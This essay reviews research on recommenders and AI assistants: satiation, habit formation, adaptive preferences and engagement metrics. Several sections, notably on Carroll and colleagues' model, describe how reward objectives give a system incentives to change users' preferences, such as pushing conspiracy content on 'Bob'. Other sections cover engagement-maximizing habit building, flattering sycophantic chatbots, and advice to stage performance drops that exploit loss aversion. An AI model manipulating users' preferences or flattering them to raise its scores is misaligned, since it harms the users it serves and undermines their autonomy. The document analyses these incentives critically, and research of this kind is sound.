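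If the rate at which the user tires is unknown, the paper's algorithm first plays each item many times in a row to tire her of it. It estimates *γ* and *λ* from the decline in her satisfaction, and only then plans what to play. With five items and 400 plays, that means about eleven consecutive plays of each.

In this model the system's score is the user's enjoyment, so resting a song can benefit her and raise the score. The paper also lets the system recommend nothing, with an expected reward of zero. But if an evening away from the assistant counts as zero, the system will undervalue Ruth's dinner with friends, however well it models her boredom.

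The same four researchers and Giulio Zhou then tested whether enjoyment depends on the order of recommendations (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*). People read 50 comics from five series and rated each from 1 to 9. One group of 40 read the series in rotation, while another of 38 read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same comics. Ratings for three of the five series were significantly higher in rotation, by up to 0.57 points. The whole session took under half an hour.

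People who read comics only occasionally preferred rotation for every series, while daily readers preferred the blocks for every series, a difference the average obscured. With only 16 to 23 people in each subgroup, this result needs repeating, but it suggests that a rule like "always add variety" would annoy some users. The study also asked people afterward whether the sequence had captured their preferences well. Those who chose their own comics were the most likely to say yes, at 81%, although two of the algorithms had earned higher total ratings. The differences were small and this part of the study was exploratory, but the sum of someone's momentary ratings may not match what they think of the whole.

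### Models in which tastes move

Rebounding bandits treat Ruth's underlying taste as fixed, so A is always worth 23 after a long enough rest. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, built models in which taste changes, each based on a known psychological effect. Mere exposure makes people like what they see often, so every recommendation moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way toward the recommended item. Operant conditioning moves her preferences toward items that turn out better than she expected and away from those that turn out worse. Hedonic adaptation makes her preferences drift back to a fixed baseline whatever the system recommends. This version of adaptation is simpler than the reference-level model and gives the system nothing to exploit.

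The simulations of operant conditioning produced booms and busts in the user's interest. A greedy recommender found something she liked and kept serving it, and each success raised her expectations until the item could no longer exceed them. A small disappointment then turned her against it, and her interest fell to almost nothing before she began to like something else. Curmei and colleagues know of no such pattern in the psychological literature, so this is a prediction to test and may only be a flaw in the model.

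Their simulations of mere exposure compared a standard recommender, which makes the best possible trade-off between ratings and variety when tastes are fixed, with one that suggested only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. The second recommender scored better on both measures, but it did so by changing what the user liked, so its better scores don't show that it served the user better.

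### When past use raises the pull of more

A break can restore enjoyment, but it can also produce craving. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* combines both effects in one model, in which a person has to balance variety against her acquired habits.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, worked out how habit and falling enjoyment can go together. In their model, past use builds up a stock, which they call consumption capital. Use adds to the stock and time wears it away:

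change in stock = current use − *δ* × stock

A harmful addiction involves both tolerance and reinforcement. Tolerance means that the more someone has used something in the past, the less satisfying the same amount of use becomes. Reinforcement means that using more now leads to using more later. The two can occur together because tolerance concerns how good the user's experience is, while reinforcement concerns how much difference further use makes to it. In an invented example, a new user's evening is worth 5 without the assistant and 7 with it. After a year of heavy use, it is worth 1 without and 5 with. The evening is now worse either way, but the gain from using the assistant has doubled from 2 to 4.

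How this looks to a developer depends on what the developer measures. Ratings of the evening fall from 7 to 5, so a system that maximized satisfaction over a long enough horizon would have reason to avoid building the stock, while one that maximized visits would have reason to build it. A survey question about how much worse off users would be without the assistant could do the most harm, because the assistant would score higher as their lives got worse.

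Becker and Murphy also give a condition for when someone is potentially addicted. It is

(*σ* + 2*δ*) × *α*<sub>cS</sub> > −*α*<sub>SS</sub>

where *α*<sub>cS</sub> is how much a larger stock increases the value of further use, −*α*<sub>SS</sub> is how quickly the cost of adding to the stock rises as it grows, and *σ* is how heavily the person discounts the future. More impatient people meet the condition more easily. When the effect is strong, there can be a tipping point. Below it, use dies away, and above it, use climbs to a high level and stays there. A temporary shock can push someone across, and their example is the stress of fighting in Vietnam. One lonely winter might do the same for Ruth.

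The same mathematics also describes beneficial addictions, in which past use makes later life better, as they suggest for jogging. If Ruth used the assistant to practice writing, her stock would be skill, and she would gain from being drawn back to it.

The theory's controversial claim is that addicts foresee all this and choose it anyway. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, which they take as proof that most smokers look ahead. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* fitted the model to survey data on American adults and also rejected the idea that smokers ignore the future. But people can care somewhat about the future without carrying out a consistent lifelong plan. Critics such as the philosopher Jon Elster point to the many addicts who are torn about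 their habit and want help controlling it. Becker and Murphy answer that people often become addicted because they are already unhappy, and would be unhappier still without the drug. The tolerance and the pull don't depend on who is right, but whether a developer can defend a habit-forming assistant by saying that its users knew what they were choosing does.

### The predicted satisfaction gap

Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, apply adaptation to AI as a whole. They predict a lasting "satisfaction gap", in which AI becomes far more capable while users become only slightly more satisfied, because people soon take each advance for granted. In their formula, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of capability:

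satisfaction = *k* × log(capability) + *b*

They combine this with the same updating rule for the reference level as above. But the gap between capability and satisfaction comes entirely from the logarithm, not from adaptation. With adaptation alone, if capability doubled every period, the difference between capability and expectation would soon double every period too, and satisfaction would keep pace. The logarithm would flatten satisfaction even for someone who never got used to anything. The size of the gap also depends on the units, because capability and satisfaction have no common scale. Capability plotted on a logarithmic axis would be a straight line.

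The paper's data are weaker than its argument. It labels all its curves of satisfaction over time as hypothetical. Its main evidence about chatbots is a study in which people used ChatGPT less after eight months, but people can use a tool less for many reasons and still be satisfied with it. For the claim that satisfaction with AI assistants levels off, the paper cites work on a different subject, how well people evaluate machine-written text. Ganuthula and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks direct empirical support and call for long-term studies of particular AI tools.

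Newer and better evidence suggests that only some kinds of satisfaction fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month and found that an AI that sought a relationship with them became less appealing, while their ratings of its helpfulness held steady. A single curve for "satisfaction with AI" would miss that difference.

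The paper's design advice deserves more suspicion than its forecast. It suggests revealing capabilities one at a time to slow the rise in expectations, which recommends the withholding strategy to human designers as good practice. It also suggests that occasional performance drops and recoveries could raise satisfaction by exploiting loss aversion, though it warns elsewhere that designers could abuse such biases. Loss aversion works against this trick. If Ruth feels losses twice as strongly as gains, her one bad evening lowers her satisfaction by 10 and the recovery raises it by only 5.

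## When the system can change what the user wants

An assistant that can't raise its user's satisfaction through better service or careful timing can instead change what she wants. Preferences are endogenous when they grow out of the same choices and experiences that people use them to judge. If a year of evenings with the assistant makes Ruth care less for other company, the assistant has partly caused her wish for more such evenings. Satisfying that wish is therefore weaker evidence that the assistant is good for her.

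### Wants that adapt to circumstances

In the old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The philosopher Jon Elster built *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016) around this case. He asked why satisfying people's wants should settle what is just, if people adjust their wants to what they can get. If only satisfied wants count, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the process in Elster's account as an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book adds that if wants adapted completely, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so the advice to satisfy their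 wants would not favor one action over another.

If Ruth loses touch with her friends and then decides that they were tiresome anyway, her assistant's developer can't cite that opinion to show that she lost nothing.

Wants also adapt to what people do all day. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviewed evidence that markets, firms and other economic institutions shape people's tastes and values. Bowles thinks people pick up most preferences the way they pick up an accent, without intending to. In one experiment he describes, less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes to matters that were not part of the tasks, including abstract values about the individual and society. He counts something as a preference only if it carries over to new situations. If Ruth talks to the assistant because her friends are busy, only her behavior has changed. Her preference may have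 changed too if she still picks the assistant when they are free.

Long relationships make such changes more likely. A fruit seller and a customer don't need to know anything about each other, and neither gains by changing the other's character. An employer who keeps the same workers for decades depends on attitudes that no contract can specify, and has years to shape them. Bowles argues that lasting exchanges can provide both the motive and the means to change a partner's preferences. A long-term assistant's relationship with its user is more like the employer's relationship with the workers.

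Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies preferences, which is a problem if the economy also changes those preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, compares this to using "a measuring rod that itself changes with the system". He proposes judging each step of a change instead of comparing distant endpoints. A step is an improvement if, by the preferences a person has when she takes it, she is better off than she was just before. A series of improvements can still end where it started. If Ruth tires of any conversation style she gets used to, her assistant could go from brisk to warm to playful and back to brisk, and she could welcome every change.

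*Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), also by von Weizsäcker, states that such circles are impossible if and only if preferences are adaptive, meaning that people value what they have more highly than they would if they were used to something else. But a path without circles can still lead somewhere troubling. A person may prefer whichever of two ways of life she is used to. Under the assumptions of von Weizsäcker's theorem, a series of welcome steps can usually lead from one of them to the other, but not back. Ruth could therefore reach a life in December that she would have refused in January, without ever taking a step she disliked.

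So "give people what they want" has no single meaning. It could refer to what Ruth wanted in January, in December, or on each evening in between, or to what she would have wanted if she had never had the assistant. The more the assistant changes her, the more these can differ.

### A model of a user who can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that learns from rewards. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns each step a number. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

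The standard model has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a set of "cognitive states", which cover anything that affects how a person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can change the state of the world, the person's cognitive state, or both, so a system can change how the person judges its actions.

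In the paper's main example, a recommender can push conspiracy theories on Bob or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking such content, and gives −100 to a step with a push and 10 to a step without one. One push turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to each further push and −100 to being left alone. If the pushing stops, he returns to his original preferences.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. Over one step, pushing him scores −100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Over two steps, pushing totals −100 + 100 = 0, still less than 20. Over three steps, it totals 100 against 30, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will push from the start. It will do this even if nobody programs it to favor conspiracy theories, because it counts the scores Bob gives after it has changed what he wants.

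An objective has an influence incentive if it rewards a system for changing the user's preferences. To test for one, Carroll and colleagues compare how the user's reward function changes under the system's best policy with how it would have changed if the system had done nothing. The objective has an influence incentive if the two differ for every best policy. This definition includes side effects, so a system can have the incentive without representing the user's preferences.

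An engineer who treats Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world and keeps a single reward function still has to choose whose judgment counts. The usual approach scores each step as Bob would at the time, so the engineer makes this choice without noticing. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has made the choice, any problem of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process, which can then be solved for the best policy.

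The term "cognitive state" is broad enough to include passing states. Someone who doesn't want a second breakfast has a different cognitive state from an hour earlier, but few people would say her preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that such passing states probably shouldn't count. However, current methods of learning rewards from people's behavior don't separate passing states from preferences, so a system may not be able to distinguish Ruth's boredom with a song from a lasting change in her taste.

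### Why neither a short nor a long horizon is safe

Bob's case depends on looking three steps ahead, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons. Their theorem covers a world without chance, in which a person has two possible reward functions and a particular action would permanently switch her from one to the other. Suppose that the long-run average reward per step a system could earn after changing her, judged by her new reward function, is higher than the most it could earn without changing her, judged by her original one. Then every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough.

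The proof works because changing someone causes a one-time loss, while the gain recurs at every step. In an invented case, the assistant loses 300 points in bad ratings while changing Ruth, after which she rates every evening one point higher than before. The assistant makes up this loss within a year. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the pushing stops, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem does not show how often real assistants have such opportunities.

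A developer might respond by keeping the system's planning horizon short. This removes some influence, since a system that plans three steps ahead can't learn a scheme that takes ten. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and leaves the reader disillusioned with whatever comes next. Suppose an ordinary article scores 3 points, clickbait scores 5, and a disillusioned reader gives the next item nothing. A system that counts one step serves the clickbait, while one that counts two steps serves an article first, because two articles score 6 and clickbait followed by anything scores 5. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could let a recommender discover how to build a habit, which takes many steps and is rewarded late.

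There may be no safe horizon length in between, either. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile with two to five, worthwhile with six to fifteen, and no longer worthwhile at sixteen. A developer who tested only horizons of five and twenty steps would miss the problem.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Some recommenders choose one video at a time but predict how long the user's whole session will last. If engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it provably ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. Real services change too much for the proof to apply exactly. Still, an assistant that picks one reply at a time could act as if it planned a month ahead if its developer trained it on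 monthly retention.

### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

Since no horizon removes every influence incentive, Carroll and colleagues turn to the objective itself and compare eight versions.

Real-time reward, the sum used for Bob, adds up the scores the person would give each step at that moment. This seems fair because whoever lives through a moment judges it, and recommenders trained on clicks come close to this objective. But besides converting Bob, it can favor influencing someone who would prefer to be left alone both before and after the influence. Suppose a user gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, but once influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. If Ruth's rating scale can shift, an assistant trained this way would have an incentive to shift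 it.

Final reward scores every step by the judgment of the person at the end. This is appealing because people often understand an experience better in hindsight. But the system can shape that later judgment, so this objective rewards influence even more readily. A single push is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because the converted Bob scores that push at 100. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual training of chatbots on human ratings close to this objective.

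Initial reward scores every step by the user's judgment at the start, so the system can't change the standard by changing the user. One problem is lock-in. If a therapy chatbot learned what to say from the initial judgments of a user who endorsed his unhealthy patterns of thought, it would keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. Learning his preferences again later might not help, because by then he might ask for the same encouragement.

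The other problem is that honoring someone's initial wishes can make him miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his assistant could motivate him to start. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and assigns a reward of −10 to each further step. An assistant that maximized his initial reward would keep encouraging him, because that objective counts only his initial preferences, which favor being a poet. Nothing in the objective limits how unhappy he can become. The assistant would also have changed his preferences, which the objective seemed to rule out.

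Natural-shift reward scores each step by the judgments the person might have had at that point without the system, weighted by how likely each was. Users can outgrow their initial wishes, but only as far as they would have alone, so helping someone develop further earns no credit. The objective also fails in Derek's case, because without the assistant he would have gone on dreaming of poetry, and judged by that dream, the objective favors sending him off to write.

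Constrained real-time reward adds up scores as the person gives them, but allows only policies that leave her reward function to develop exactly as it would have without the system. This rules out influence by definition, but it also rules out nearly everything a teacher or therapist does. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

Myopic reward counts only the person's score at the current step, so the system has no incentive to change her for the sake of later scores. It still serves clickbait, and it still pushes Derek, who is keen when it pushes him. It also can't do anything useful that requires planning.

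Privileged reward treats one cognitive state as correct and scores every step by that state's judgment. This would work if someone knew which of Ruth's possible selves to trust, perhaps a better informed one. But the objective can't identify that self, and satisfying the chosen self's wishes can turn the user into someone else. For example, a developer who trusted the ambitious Derek would produce the unhappy Derek.

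The last objective is to choose a policy that is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every self the person could become would score it at least as high as doing nothing. Policies that meet this test are still ruled out if they could be improved for one self without becoming worse for another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which is best, but both think either career is better than staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either. The objective's weakness is that it is too cautious, because any self the system could bring about can veto a policy, even a self that nobody would want to consult, and doing nothing is often the only option left.

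| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | Only at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Push until the last step | Never |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Keep pushing | Always |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Keep pushing | Always |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Never |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Keep pushing | Until the reader is disillusioned |
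| Privileged | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| Unambiguously desirable | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Never |

The table gives the best policy under each objective, according to Carroll and colleagues. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories in each case. Final reward has a strange result for Derek. The system lets him stop writing just before the end, and he then becomes the ambitious man again, who approves of his years as a miserable poet.

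### How much depends on the numbers and the baseline

Over any horizon, the system has an incentive to change a person only if the changed person gives higher scores than the unchanged one, which the theorem also requires. If the converted Bob gave each push 20 instead of 100, the system would gain from pushing only from the thirteenth step. If he gave it 10, the same score his old self gives to being left alone, the system would never gain from pushing.

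Carroll and colleagues defend their numbers as the kind a system might learn by asking Bob, in each cognitive state, to score every possible step. A critic could reply that if converting Bob is so terrible, the original Bob should object more strongly than −100, in proportion to the time he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep giving more extreme scores forever. Adding their scores assumes that a point from one means as much as a point from the other, and Bob's answers can't establish that. The unambiguously desirable objective avoids this assumption by comparing policies separately for each self.

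The examples therefore prove that each objective can fail in some cases, by influencing people badly or by doing too little. They don't show how often it would fail with real users. The model assumes perfect knowledge of the user's reward functions and how they change, which no developer has. The objectives conflict even with that knowledge, so better measurement alone wouldn't settle which one to use.

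Changing the story while keeping the numbers can also reverse people's intuitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her there. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Those are Bob's numbers, but many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and not want the recommender to convert Bob. A formula that takes only these numbers as input has to treat the two cases alike, so each objective that leaves Bob unconverted also leaves Diana on the couch. A developer could favor the energetic Diana and the original Bob by hand, but couldn't do that for everything Ruth might discuss with an assistant.

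An obvious objection is that the model leaves out how the cases differ, since conspiracy theories change Bob by misleading him and exercise doesn't mislead Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that developers could capture everything relevant in practice. Their model also has no direct way to record how people feel about being influenced, which is central to theories of reflective endorsement.

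The baseline of doing nothing is also hard to define. For Bob, inaction clearly means not showing him conspiracy theories. But a news recommender has to show something, so in the clickbait example the paper treats ordinary news as inaction and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. For Ruth, inaction could mean an assistant that never replies, a plain one that remembers nothing, or whatever she would have used instead. If she would have used a more manipulative app, constrained real-time reward would require her assistant to leave her with the preferences that app would have given her. The baseline also doesn't distinguish good influence, such as an assistant teaching Ruth to enjoy writing, from bad influence, such as the recommender's effect on Bob.

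Later theoretical work develops this diagnosis. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, nobody can distinguish a system that respects people's preferences from one that succeeds by shaping them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole societies, whose values change between generations and after sudden shocks. Someone would then have to decide which generation's judgment counts, as well as which version of Ruth should judge.

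### Experiments on induced preference change

Researchers have also begun to measure whether talking to an AI changes what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference, and analyzed the results for 944 of them. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

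Most of the gap came from the people who talked to a human listener, whom they found less judgmental than they had expected. About two thirds of participants had picked the chatbot before the conversation, and the chatbot group's share hardly changed afterward. Five minutes with the chatbot may therefore have changed the overall split very little compared with having no conversation.

Among people who had first asked for a human, those who were given the chatbot instead were more likely to choose AI next time than those who got a person. They also came to think the chatbot offered as much emotional support as people who had chosen AI had expected at the outset. They may simply have learned that the chatbot was better than they had thought. In the model of changing rewards, a corrected belief and a manipulated taste are both changes in cognitive state, but most people would object only to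 the manipulation.

Participants made these choices immediately after a single conversation, so Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal, non-personal or open topics. People's preferences shifted toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, we can't tell how their preferences would have developed without an assistant. Bob's problem would arise only if conversation changes preferences and training rewards a system for changing them, and the trial tested only the first of these conditions.

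An assistant might also change how its user feels about the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that effect for chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. The researchers surveyed people weekly about the chatbot they had been using. One possible explanation is that an agreeable chatbot raises the reference level for conversation, so ordinary friends fall short of it. Ruth might then enjoy the assistant no more than before but choose it more often, because an evening with her friends had become less appealing.

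## Why more use can mean less value to the user

Even if Ruth's tastes never change, she can use something for longer and get less out of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it. The paper is about feeds of posts and videos, and it assumes a company that sincerely wants its users to be happy but sees only what they do.

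### A user of two minds

In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's utility, the good it gets from the session, counts as the user's. Suppose Ruth opens a video app. While her reflective side is still interested, each video is worth *v* to her on average. For each video, she also gives up *W*, the value of whatever she would otherwise have done with the time (her "outside option"). After each video there is a chance *q* that her reflective side wants another. There is also a chance *p* that the video hooks her impulsive side, and then she starts the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

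On average, Ruth's reflective side wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then she would like to stop, but impulse carries her through another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos. Her reflective side gets nothing from these, and each still costs her *W*. So:

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Her reflective side can foresee all this, so she doesn't open the app if her expected utility is below zero.

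Let *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so she wants five videos and gains 1 point from each. If no video hooks her, she watches five, for a utility of 5. At *p* = 0.5 she watches six on average, for a utility of 4. At *p* = 0.8 she watches nine, for a utility of 1, and at *p* = 5/6 she watches ten, for a utility of 0. If *p* rises further, she quits.

If a company raised *p* gradually, sessions would get longer at every step until users suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can vary only *p*, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. They think this may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. Unlike addiction in Becker and Murphy's theory, moreishness doesn't build up over time, so Ruth's earlier evenings don't affect later ones.

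### What session data leave out

Sessions also get longer when content gets better. If *p* stays at zero and *q* rises from 0.8 to 8/9, Ruth again watches nine videos on average, but her utility is 9 instead of 1.

Studying the full distribution of session lengths may not help the company either, because *p* and *q* affect it in exactly the same way. If videos are worth 4 each and *W* is still 1, Ruth's utility is 14 when *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5, but only 2 when those values are swapped. Sessions average six videos in both cases and have the same distribution of lengths.

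Long sessions can be a bad sign even when the user isn't acting on impulse. Ruth may watch a series of instructional videos when one short video would have solved her problem. With *p* at zero, she watches two videos and gets a utility of 6 if each video is worth 4 and *q* is 0.5, but she watches five and gets a utility of 5 if each is worth 2 and *q* is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or it holds her interest for longer but gives her less value per item.

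To tell these cases apart, the company could survey users after their sessions and test whether satisfaction rises or falls when a change to the product makes sessions longer. This is a better test than comparing the ratings of longer and shorter sessions. In the first worked example, Ruth's longest sessions are mostly ones in which she stayed interested, so longer sessions would still get better ratings than shorter ones at *p* = 0.75, even though moreishness has already cut her utility from 5 to 2.

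Breaks also provide evidence, because they barely affect people who are still interested but give people who have stayed on impulse a chance to leave. If many users leave at a break, the content is probably moreish. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing reminders during long ChatGPT sessions, with one button to keep chatting and another labeled "This was helpful", so OpenAI could in principle run this test on an assistant.

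The company can also learn from how many people visit, because the reflective side decides whether to visit at all. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the people with better things to do are probably leaving. But Ruth would open the app just as reliably for a utility of 1 as for a utility of 5, so her retention shows only that she expects to gain something.

### When use and value rise together

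Moreish content is sometimes better content. Suppose each video's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*.

| *p* | Videos per session | Utility if *v* = 2 | Utility if *v* = 2 + *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | She stays away | 0.5 |

In the last column, session length and utility rise together until *p* is about 0.55. After that, sessions keep getting longer while utility falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9. A company could therefore find that engagement tracked satisfaction well, and then keep increasing engagement after that was no longer true.

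Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best utility available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. More accurate recommendations can also help both users and the platform. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, includes a model in which better recommendations lead people from a popular default to the title that suits them best, and more people end up watching something.

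A product that makes people want more can even be useful if their alternatives are bad. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) separates an item's enrichment, the lasting value it gives, from its temptation, its immediate pull. One of the three researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

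In an invented example, a man chooses the option with the strongest pull, which is one quarter its enrichment score plus three quarters its temptation score. His alternative to any recommendation is online gambling, which scores 0 for enrichment and 8 for temptation, giving it a pull of 6. A documentary that scores 8 and 2 has a pull of only 3.5, so recommending it leaves him gambling. A cat video that scores 1 and 9 has a pull of 7, which is enough to draw him away. A popular science show that scores 5 and 7 is a better recommendation, because its pull of 6.5 is also enough and it enriches him more. For a student whose alternative is studying, which scores 9 and 3, the pull to beat is only 4.5. The cat video and the science show would both distract her. The documentary is the best recommendation for her because its pull is too weak to interrupt her studying.

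In Anwar and colleagues' simulations, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment alone when users' alternatives to the platform were worse than the platform itself, but it mostly reduced the enrichment users got when the alternatives were better. The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the results don't show how real viewers would respond. But a developer can't tell whether to make Ruth's assistant more appealing without knowing whether her evenings with it replace dinner with friends or hours of scrolling.

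### A patient platform can do well on both

Engagement can also be a poor measure of value for users with no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who always choose what they value most from two recommendations and an outside option. Most of them enjoy popular items and dislike niche ones, but a small minority loves the niche ones. The platform counts each choice once, however much the person values the item. If the minority is small enough, the platform maximizes engagement by recommending only popular items, so it never identifies the people who would have loved the niche ones.

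The alternative policy starts by showing each person one popular item and one niche item. It switches to popular items once the person's choices suggest she is less likely to be a niche lover than the platform first assumed. When niche lovers are very rare and very keen, it switches after one refusal.

For a platform that counts only the current round, this policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. For a patient platform that values each round 1% less than the one before, it lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. As the platform becomes more patient, the policy comes close to the best possible result on both measures.

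The size of the gain depends on an extreme assumption about the minority. If one person in a hundred loves niche items, each such item in the model is worth 99 to her and −1 to everyone else, and the smaller the minority, the more its members love these items. So nearly all the benefit goes to very few people. Simulations with less extreme tastes often showed a gain too, but the model leaves out satiation and inner conflict. Showing Ruth new things could help a platform discover what she loves, but it wouldn't protect her from moreish videos.

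### What it costs users to steer

Users can try to correct an algorithm themselves. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared to influence their feeds. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the example of a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song because she doesn't want many more like it.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worth her while. The reflective side decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive side decides for how long, and the algorithm maximizes total engagement. Tempting content holds everyone's attention for longer, but some users get more reward from something else. In the hardest case, so many others like the tempting content that such a user can change her recommendations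 only by refusing it outright. This pays off only if

user's horizon > *r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

where *r*(*a*) is her reward from tempting content and *r*(*b*) is her reward from the content she would rather have.

Suppose Ruth gets 8 points from each tempting item and 10 from each better one. If she refuses the first tempting item, she gets nothing for it and then 10 points from each later item. After five items she has 40 points either way, so refusing benefits her only if she looks more than five items ahead. If the tempting items gave her 9.5 points each, she would have to look more than twenty ahead. With a shorter horizon, she accepts the tempting content, and the algorithm has no incentive to offer her anything else.

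A button that takes her a little effort to use can make steering easier. Clicking it lets her show that she dislikes a recommendation without giving up everything she enjoys about it. If the click loses her 1 point and tempting content holds her attention twice as long as the alternative, the required horizon in the first example falls from 5 to 3.5. In a chat, a typed request such as "stop asking me follow-up questions" could serve the same purpose if the system acts on it. But Shirali assumes that users know what rewards them. Ruth may not know which of her evenings with the assistant were good for her, in which case she can't steer it well.

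### Whether the reflective side is the real one

All the utilities in the two-sided model depend on which side's judgment counts. Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose the reflective side and treat impulse as an obstacle to what the person "actually" wants. Bloom asks in *First Person Plural* (2008) whether people are always better off when their "Good Self" wins.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to a similar assumption in economics. They think economists who try to recover people's "true" preferences from inconsistent choices imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a flawed human being. In one experiment they discuss, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars rather than apples, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier.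 The time of day they chose seems irrelevant to what they should eat next week, but the inconsistency doesn't show which choice is the mistake. Similarly, a parent may have good reason to limit a small child's chocolate, but the child isn't mistaken in wanting it, because the pleasure is real.

The objection isn't decisive. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for such preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. Structural rationality doesn't require an inner agent. Impulse and reflection also need not always conflict. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), reflection overrides impulse only when the impulsive choice isn't good enough.

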